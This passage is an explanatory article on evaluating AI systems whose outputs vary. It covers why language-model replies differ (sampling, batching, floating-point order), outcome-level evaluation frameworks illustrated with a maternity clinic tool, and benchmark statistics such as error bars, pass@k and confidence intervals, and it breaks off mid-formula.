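# Evaluating AI systems whose outputs vary: model scores and outcome measures

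## What a varying system is, and what can be measured about it

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to learn how well they work and what harm they might do. Testers of ordinary software assume that the same input always produces the same output. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question, even when one person asks it twice. This property is called nondeterminism. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, concludes that traditional software tests are not enough for such systems.

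A single test score for a varying system depends partly on luck. Even a score free of luck would measure only the system's answers, while the people who pay for the system or depend on it usually care about the effects of those answers, such as whether a student learned or a patient recovered.

Suppose a maternity clinic gives its nurses an advice tool built on a language model. A nurse types in what a patient reports, and the tool returns a few sentences of advice. One patient has had a headache and vomiting since yesterday morning and can't see properly. The clinic is invented, but the patient comes from *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, which uses her case to show how evaluators score an AI helpline for pregnant women. The right response is to get her to a medical professional straight away, because these symptoms together can be a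 danger sign.

### How a model produces text, and why the text varies

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about 3.5 English characters each for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this process until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

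The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. "All" is the most likely next word, but a random draw will produce one of the other three more often than not. The chance that two separate draws agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is about 0.33, so two users with this prompt would get different first words about two times in three.

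Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference at the start can grow. In the clinic, a reply that happens to open by saying headaches are common in pregnancy may go on to reassure the patient, while one that opens with her eyesight is more likely to end with a call to the doctor.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before it converts the scores to probabilities. With $u_w$ for the score of token $w$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing $w$ is

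$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower values stretch the gaps between scores and favour the front-runner: in the textbook example "all" climbs from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1, where two draws would agree about nine times in ten. At a temperature of 10 the four words are almost equally likely. At zero the division makes no sense, and by convention the software takes the likeliest token every time. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding, and explain that developers avoid it in practice because the text comes out generic and repetitive.

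In theory, greedy decoding removes the variation, because the same model given the same text must make the same choices. In practice, the outputs of real services still vary. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers who use Claude warns that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. Small numerical differences inside the servers are one cause. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject requests that set a temperature other than the default, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Testers therefore can't reduce these models' variation by lowering the temperature, and have to measure it instead.

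Outputs can vary for more reasons when the system is an agent, meaning a model that acts in several steps with tools, together with the software that runs it (the scaffold). If the clinic built its tool as an agent, it would look up the patient's blood pressure readings, search the national guideline and perhaps book a transfer to hospital before replying. OpenAI counts the choice of tool as an added source of nondeterminism, along with the decision to hand a case from one agent to another when several share the work. Mistakes also compound. If an agent needs ten steps and independently gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The scaffold affects all of this, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions.

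### Measuring one tool in several ways

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The clinic might collect fifty past complaints, ask its doctors to write an ideal reply to each, and score the tool's replies against theirs. A run is one complete attempt by the system, at a single task or at the whole set. (Anthropic calls an attempt at one task a trial.) If the tool sends the woman with the headache to a doctor nine times in ten, a single run will produce only a pass or a fail on her case, so it can't show that the rate is 90%.

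A benchmark score is a model-level metric, which evaluators compute from the system's outputs without observing what those outputs do for anyone. In the helpline illustration, Abrol and colleagues rate replies out of five for relevance, empathy and completeness. The reply to the headache case, which offers to connect the woman to a nurse, gets 93% overall, and would get the same score whether or not a nurse answered. A reply that tells a woman upset about her mother-in-law to ask a health question instead gets 67%. Such ratings are quick to repeat after every change to the tool, and Abrol and colleagues advise repeating them to find the version whose scores vary least as well as the one with the highest average.

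A process measure shows how well people carried out the work. Senior doctors could read the records of a few hundred visits and judge what share of the nurses' diagnoses were correct. The result also depends on the nurses, who may ignore the tool's good advice or overrule its bad advice. A task outcome is whether the people who need the finished work accept it or can use it. If the tool drafts referral letters, the clinic can count how many the hospital accepts without sending them back. A human outcome is a change in what people know, what they do or what happens to them, such as nurses getting better at spotting danger signs or a patient reaching hospital in time.

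Any of these can change without the others changing. The tool may word its advice differently in each of ten runs but refer the woman to a doctor every time, so the variation makes no difference to her. It may be right every time without improving outcomes because the district's hospital has no free bed. Its benchmark score may rise because its replies have become more complete, while busy nurses stop reading them because they are longer.

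Engineers also use "outcome" in a narrower sense, which can mislead. Anthropic uses it for the state of the software environment at the end of an attempt. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the database is better than trusting the agent's message, but a hospital transfer recorded in the clinic's booking system would pass this kind of check even if the ambulance never came. By the definitions above, it is therefore still a model-level metric.

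### Gothelf's question

Varying outputs also make it harder for software product designers to choose what to measure. *Finding outcomes for non-deterministic systems*, by Jeff Gothelf, defines outcomes as measurable changes in human behaviour that drive business results. Gothelf, who writes for product managers, says such outcomes used to be fairly easy to choose because designers had a good idea of what people would put into a product and what would come out. Now ten users can make the same request and get ten different results, some of them wrong. He suggests looking beyond the output and asking what people will do differently if the answer they get is valuable, and what they will do if it is useless.

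He looks for signs immediately after a query. The user may leave, rephrase the query, ask one or more follow-up questions, or type obscenities. None of these is good or bad in itself. A nurse who closes the tool at once may have got what she needed or given up. A string of related questions could be what the designers of a research tool hoped for, but in an emergency it is probably a bad sign.

Gothelf concedes that without direct feedback from users, their behaviour can't show whether the product is valuable. In the clinic, even that feedback would not be enough, because a nurse can be grateful for advice that was wrong. His question also concerns the product's users, which leaves out the patient.

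### The four levels of the Generative AI Evaluation Playbook

One evaluation scheme that covers outcomes for patients comes from international development, where charities and governments now run AI tutors, health assistants and farming advisers in low- and middle-income countries. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes how advisers to these projects disagreed about what "evaluation" meant. Engineers use the word for rapid tests of a model against a benchmark, while development economists use it for painstaking studies such as randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people to get a product or go without it.

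Abrol and colleagues put both kinds into one sequence of four levels in April 2025. That December, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gathered 30 experts to debate the levels and agree on a vocabulary (described in *The London Convening*). The center's resulting *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, published in April 2026, assigns a question to each level. The last column below applies these questions to the clinic.

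| Level | Question | Typical measure | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Scores against a set of ideal replies | Share of stored complaints that get safe, accurate advice |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Share of people who try it, and who come back | Nurses who still use the tool after a month |
| 3. User | Does it affect users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour? | Usage records combined with a short survey | How often nurses check blood pressure when a patient reports a headache |
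| 4. Impact | Does it improve development outcomes? | Health, learning or income, against a comparison group | Severe complications in clinics with and without the tool |

The Center for Global Development also sets a floor for each level. A team at level 1 needs at least 30 to 50 test items that represent real use, a process for experts to review the replies, at least one safety measure, and a pass mark for each measure before the product goes out. At level 2 it counts first use and repeated use, talks to users, and tries out improvements in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people. At level 3 it pairs one measure of behaviour with a brief self-report and checks both against something outside the product. (Data from levels 2 and 3 can also feed a surrogate index, a combined early stand-in for the final outcome.)

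Level 4 requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the product. The comparison can be with an existing alternative, such as the paper guideline the clinic's nurses presumably had before the tool. The team must also freeze the product during the study or limit it to a few versions, because otherwise it will be unclear which version the study tested.

The playbook's level 1 covers model-level metrics, level 3 covers earlier human outcomes, and level 4 covers later ones. Process measures and task outcomes have no level of their own. They probably lack one because the playbook focuses on advice products, and a farmer who asks about fertiliser doesn't submit finished work for anyone to accept. (The playbook does include a "process evaluation", but it checks whether staff are using the tool as planned and doesn't judge their diagnoses.) The gap matters more for a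 clinic that sends out referral letters or a company that uses AI to write software.

Digital Green's FarmerChat, which gives farming advice to around 1.6 million smallholders in six countries, has figures for most of the levels. They come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote. At level 1, extra training raised the model's average recall, the share of correct responses it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop-advice benchmark. At level 2, removing a long registration form improved sign-up completion by 21%. Users who opened its visual stories also had longer sessions, but according to the post, this could reflect confusion as easily as interest. Gothelf's ambiguity therefore arises even in a product with 16 million logged interactions.

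At level 3, around seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey reported taking practical action on their farms because of the advice. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show whether the action did any good. If the model still misses a fair share of the right answers, farmers' readiness to act on its advice could be a concern. Randomised trials now under way with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux are meant to settle whether acting on the advice helps, which is level 4.

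### Where evaluators disagree

Evaluators who distrust single scores disagree about the remedy. Some want to improve the statistics of benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus object in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on agents report a score from one run per task, so a gain of two or three percentage points may be noise. Others want to improve validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it does. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the static benchmarks now in common use fall short on validity. They also argue for measuring people as they use a system, noting that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took human interaction into account. The Center for Global Development and its partners want evaluators to do all three in stages.

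Evaluators disagree even about the order of the stages. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to ask for model results before they demand an impact study, because they think an unreliable system is unlikely to improve anyone's life. IDinsight, in *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, would run an impact evaluation as soon as the model and product work as expected, to get a baseline. It would then refine the product with A/B tests, using proxies where necessary, and run another impact evaluation once the product, its users or the world had changed enough to justify the cost. A team that delays its first impact study may spend longer improving a product that helps nobody.

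## Why the same request gets different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measures how much one model's replies vary even with greedy decoding (temperature zero). The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens for each reply. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

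All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Those 992 must have split many more times after that, since no complete reply appeared more than 78 times.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, and round the result of each addition. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the format keeps three digits, so adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4.

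Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Take 0.1 and 1e20, which is a one followed by twenty zeros. An ordinary computer keeps about 16 significant digits, and their exact sum needs 22, so the 0.1 disappears:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The errors from changing the order of addition are usually far smaller. Thinking Machines Lab also took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero. A language model adds long lists of numbers many times for every token it produces, so these errors have many chances to occur.

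### How other people's requests change the order

Serving software groups requests from different users into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together, because handling one request at a time would leave much of the server's hardware idle. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software adds new requests and removes finished ones between steps, so the batch size can change from one token to the next.

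Their example is a request that needs the sum of four numbers, $a+b+c+d$, on a processor with two cores. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum so that one core computes $a+b$ while the other computes $c+d$, and the processor then adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, the software can use both cores without splitting any sum, so each core takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. Suppose $a$ is 1000, the other three numbers are 4 each, and the computer rounds each result to three significant digits. In the split sum, $a+b$ rounds to 1000 and $c+d$ is 8, so the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. From left to right, the total stays at 1000, because each time a 4 is added, 1004 rounds back to 1000.

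A nurse who types the same complaint into the clinic's tool at midnight and on a busy Monday morning may get slightly different next-token scores because the batch sizes may differ. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that some groups of batch sizes gave identical results, but these groups became rarer as the text got longer.

Servers can also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured the effect of each on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The next-token scores matched to the last bit in 177 of 296 comparisons when they varied the batch, in 49 of 90 when the pieces of the prompt differed in size, and in 3 of 14 when the server reused stored work.

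### How one token changes a whole reply

These differences usually don't affect the text, because a change in the last digits can't reorder tokens with probabilities as far apart as 0.44 and 0.33. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the change can swap them. The model then continues from different words, so its scores can differ by much more than a rounding error.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them under a load of about six requests a second, and compared the two sets of replies over 512 tokens. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some replies matched all the way through. After the first mismatch, most pairs matched for few or no tokens before the next one.

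Many of the resulting differences are harmless, like the two ways of saying where Feynman was born, but some aren't. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model gave a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). Server load is therefore one way that chance can affect a benchmark score.

### Why parallel processing is only part of the explanation

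Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel processing combined with rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work at the same time. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can give a different total from identical inputs.

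When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time, although the calculation was parallel and involved rounding. The forward pass, which turns the text so far into scores for the next token, typically contains no atomic adds, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Programmers have found efficient ways to combine the cores' partial sums in a fixed order instead. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes atomic adds as uncommon in the forward pass of modern models. Some code does use them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, for example, mentions replacing them in the code that applies LoRA, a small add-on that customises a model.

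So a user can get different replies to the same request even when the server's forward pass is deterministic. If exactly the same requests reached the server in the same batches, everyone would get the same replies as before. The other users' requests are part of the server's input, but the nurse neither sees nor controls them, so their effect on her replies looks random to her. Changing the type of chip wouldn't help, because servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs also handle requests in batches.

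Other people's requests may also affect answers from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. If an expert can take only so many tokens at once, those requests can affect which experts a token goes through, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but this effect probably played no part in the Feynman test, because fixing the order of addition alone removed all the variation.

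### The repair and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up lists of numbers so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size, and it calls these operations batch-invariant. In the example with four numbers, the software would always compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ separately and then combine them, even when there are enough requests to make the split unnecessary. For attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, the lab fixed the size of each piece of work. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Ordinary software might cut the same text into four pieces of 250, or into more or fewer pieces, depending on how busy the processor is.

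With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. Generation is slower, though, because the software can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. In a test on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant operations. A better attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal.

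Estimates of the slowdown have varied widely since then. SGLang, another open-source serving program, adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% with the two faster of SGLang's three attention routines. In its hardest test, 50 trials that had produced up to 18 different outputs now all produced the same one. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns when they ran larger models across four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The larger models and heavier loads probably explain much of the gap.

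Users who don't need repeatable replies can get slower ones too. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens a second for eleven requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

The slowdown may not last. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast methods and fix only the few settings that depend on the batch, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard. Zhao and colleagues fill each batch with dummy entries while the model is writing, so that the batch size never changes. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built batch-invariant operations into the training and serving of its latest models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as "minimal".

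### Adoption by late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now turn on a deterministic mode, but few will get it by default. In late November 2026, vLLM still labelled its version a beta, and operators had to turn it on. SGLang's version is also off by default.

The modes don't always work. In September 2026 Qin and colleagues tried each program's mode with two attention routines. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with a routine called Triton, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed while the model was writing a reply and scores for the same text when they fed it in all at once. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every kind of test. Gemma 3 isn't among the models that vLLM lists as verified, so an evaluator would do well to check the list before relying on the switch. (A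 mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change any words.)

A clinic that rents its model from a provider can't turn on these modes itself. Some providers offer a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. They also offer a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. Microsoft warns that replies can still vary when the seed and fingerprint stay the same, and that longer replies generally vary more. Batching would explain both, since the fingerprint doesn't record how busy the server is and a longer reply contains more near-ties.

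### The other sources of variation

Batch-invariant operations leave several other sources of variation in place. The table applies each of them to the clinic's tool.

| Source | Example in the clinic | How to hold it still in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | The nurse asks at a busy hour | Batch-invariant operations |
| Hardware and serving software | The provider moves the model to newer chips | Keep the same machines and software versions |
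| Deliberate sampling | The software makes a different random draw | Fix the seed as well as the order of addition |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model but keeps its name | Use a fixed version, if the provider offers one |
| Tools and environment | The guideline search returns a revised page | Freeze a copy of the tools and records |
| Wording | Another nurse describes the same symptoms differently | Not possible: test several wordings |

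Hardware can affect the answer because it can change the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to a fixed set of machines, software versions and number formats. Even the number of GPUs that share a model can affect the result, although *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes a fix.

Deliberate sampling can produce much larger differences than rounding, but tests that use it can still be repeatable. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the same request with the same seed gives the same reply. A tester who wants ten varied replies can use ten seeds, then reuse those seeds later to get the same ten replies.

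Model updates are harder to control because users may not know about them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change a model's weights, its safety policies and the software around it without changing the address that customers' programs call. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tried to detect such changes from outside by requesting a single token every hour from 189 services at ten providers for more than four months and recording the returned probabilities. It identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services that ran open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked about some of these changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Cohere warns that internal updates may also invalidate a seed.

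With an agent, the surroundings can change while the model stays the same. The clinic's tool may recommend a transfer on Monday and not on Tuesday because the hospital's bed list has changed, and both replies could be right. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing every update to a model, search index, tool or policy against a stored set of requests and counting how often the type of outcome changes:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

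Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ of the system does with request $x$, such as answering it or passing it to a human. *RADE* acknowledges that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Sampling can also change the outcome when the version stays the same. If the tool refers the woman with the headache nine times in ten, two independent runs of the same version will produce different outcomes 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). The clinic would need to know how often the old version's outcomes differ between runs before attributing changes to an update.

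### Repeatable and still unreliable

Nondeterminism strictly means different outputs from the same input, so it doesn't cover a change of wording, which creates a new input. A batch-invariant server can therefore meet its guarantee in full and still give one nurse good advice and another bad advice about the same patient if they word the question differently. The nurses would find the tool inconsistent, because they asked for the same thing. Something similar happened in a medical trial, where two participants described nearly the same symptoms and got opposite advice.

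Suppose ten nurses each describe the headache case in their own words to a tool that always gives the same reply to the same wording. One types "headache and vomiting since yesterday morning, can't see properly", another "bad head, being sick, eyes blurry". Six nurses get advice to refer the patient, and four get a reply that headaches are common in pregnancy. The tool would pass any test of repeatability, but a nurse picked at random would have a 40% chance of getting bad advice.

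Another tool might sample its replies and get each wording right 90% of the time. Two runs on the same wording would agree on whether to refer the woman only 82% of the time, but a nurse would get bad advice only 10% of the time. If the tool's errors are independent, taking the majority of three replies would raise its accuracy to about 97%. This wouldn't help the repeatable tool, which would give the same wrong reply each time. To find the repeatable tool's four failures, the clinic would have to collect the different ways nurses describe the case and try each one.

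## The statistics of scoring a system that varies

Suppose two agents each score 60% on the same 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks in every run and always fails the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task, so it solves a different set each time. They would tie on a leaderboard, but an engineer could give the 40 tasks A fails to a person and leave the rest to A. That wouldn't work with B, which might fail any task on the next attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same contrast and asks NIST, the US standards agency, to treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside accuracy.

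Evaluators can tell such agents apart by giving each task its own chance of success, $p_i$ for task $i$. A's chance is 1 on sixty tasks and 0 on the other forty, while B's is 0.6 on every task. The average of these chances is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is 0.6 for both agents. Evaluators can estimate that average from a single run, but not how much the chances vary across tasks.

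### Variation between tasks and within them

Several current recommendations on error bars for benchmarks go back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A score can then miss the system's true average over the pool because the sample contains too many easy tasks, or because the system got lucky on the tasks in it. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

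$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

The between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chances $p_i$ differ from one task to another. The within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much results on the same task differ from run to run, and for pass-or-fail tasks it is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Repeating runs reduces only the within-task contribution to the variance of the average score, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

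The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the score and the true average. A's chances are 0.4 above the average on sixty tasks and 0.6 below it on forty, so its between-task variance is 0.24. Its within-task variance is zero. B has no between-task variance and a within-task variance of 0.6 × 0.4, which is also 0.24. After one run, both agents have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. Nine more runs of A only repeat the first, so its standard error stays at 4.9 points. After the same number of runs, B's falls to $\sqrt{0.024/100}$, about 1.5 points.

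These figures apply to claims about new tasks. For a claim about only these 100 tasks, the between-task part drops out of the formula. One run then leaves no uncertainty about A's score, because A would get the same results on another run.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks, one run | 0 | 4.9 |
| These 100 tasks, ten runs | 0 | 1.5 |
| New tasks of the same kind, one run | 4.9 | 4.9 |
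| New tasks of the same kind, ten runs | 4.9 | 1.5 |

In February 2026 NIST published a report on this problem by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show which has the higher generalised accuracy, so it may be safe to claim that one model beats the other on the test but only a guess that it is better at that kind of work.

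Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. Miller considers a case where the chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. Two runs cut the total variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. NIST gives a real example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, where a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, a little like agent A. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, they were closer to agent B.

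An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. If the score is meant to generalize to new tasks, adding tasks is always better than repeating them, as long as unused tasks remain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to divide 400 attempts when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each.

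Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the within-task variance. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run stays the same, and more runs can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%, which overstates how well the model performs for users at the normal temperature.

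When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can instead read the probability the model gives to the correct token. This removes the within-task variance without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

### Retries, and services that must work every time

B's variation is useful to someone who can try again and a problem for someone who can't. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If attempts are independent, these equal $1-(1-p_i)^k$ and $p_i^k$ for task $i$. The benchmark's figure for each is the average over tasks.

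With five attempts, A's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, because retries don't change its results. B has a pass@5 of 99% ($1-0.4^5$) and a pass^5 of 7.8% ($0.6^5$). Pass^5 has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall score of 60% to the fifth power would give 7.8% for both agents, which is far too low for A.

Evaluators don't know the true chances and have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate its pass@k (left) and pass^k (right) as

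$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

and then average each figure over all the tasks. They credit pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen, and pass^k to the makers of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. The symbol $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $m$. Suppose a task succeeded in three of ten runs and $k$ is two. There are 45 possible pairs of runs. In 21 of them both runs failed, and in three both succeeded, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%.

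Squaring the observed rate of 30% would give 9% for pass^2. This shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the square by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The counting formula is right on average, but it needs at least $k$ runs of every task.

One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it solved some tasks on every attempt and failed the rest on every attempt, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had the same chance of solving every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

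Pass@k suits work with a reliable checker, such as a program that tests code or verifies a mathematical proof. The agent can keep trying until an answer passes, which makes B far more useful than A. A faulty checker undermines this approach, especially on hard tasks. If an agent gets a task right only 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, nearly half of the answers that pass will be wrong.

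Without a checker, retries help much less. On questions with only two possible answers, taking the majority answer from five attempts would raise B's accuracy from 60% to just 68%.

Pass^k suits a service that must work every time. The clinic's tool refers the woman with the headache nine times in ten. If five women with the same complaint came in, the tool would have only a 59% chance of referring all five. The right $k$ depends on how many times in a row the service has to succeed, and any system with some chance of failure on every task will score close to zero if $k$ is large enough. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, tells evaluators to choose between pass@k, a majority vote and a plain average according to what they want to measure, and to document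 the choice.

### Confidence intervals and small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so after one run each agent's interval is about 50% to 70%. If evaluators repeated this many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true average.

If the clinic sets a pass mark of 80% and its tool gets 41 of the fifty stored complaints right, the tool passes with 82%. But the interval runs from 71% to 93%, so the true rate could well be below the mark. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute raise the same problem with AI developers' safety frameworks that define danger thresholds as single values. They ask whether, with a threshold for concern of 25%, a model that scores 24.9% is harmless and one that scores 25.1% is a risk. They want such decisions to take account of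 the whole range of plausible values.

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent results approximately follows. Fifty results may be too few for that approximation to be accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small benchmarks for systems whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and it missed more often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators make by resampling their results thousands of times, also missed too often.

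The usual formula fails when a system gets every question right. Its standard error is then $\sqrt{1\times 0/n}$, which is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions that standard software includes, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ successes in $N$ questions, the accuracy has a Beta$(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

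The Wilson interval for a perfect score on fifty complaints runs from 93% to 100%. The Center for Global Development's playbook allows as few as thirty test items. The interval for a perfect score on thirty starts at 89%, so a tool that passes all thirty could still fail about one real case in nine.

Miller's advice to use the normal approximation assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works for benchmarks with thousands. They don't name a minimum size because it depends on the test. Since the alternatives take almost no computing time and do no worse on large tests, there seems to be little reason to keep the approximation for simple pass rates.

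### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent, but many aren't. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. MGSM, a multilingual maths test, contains the same 250 problems in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions provide much less information than 2,500 different problems would.

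Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists already use for data on people from the same school or village:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}$$

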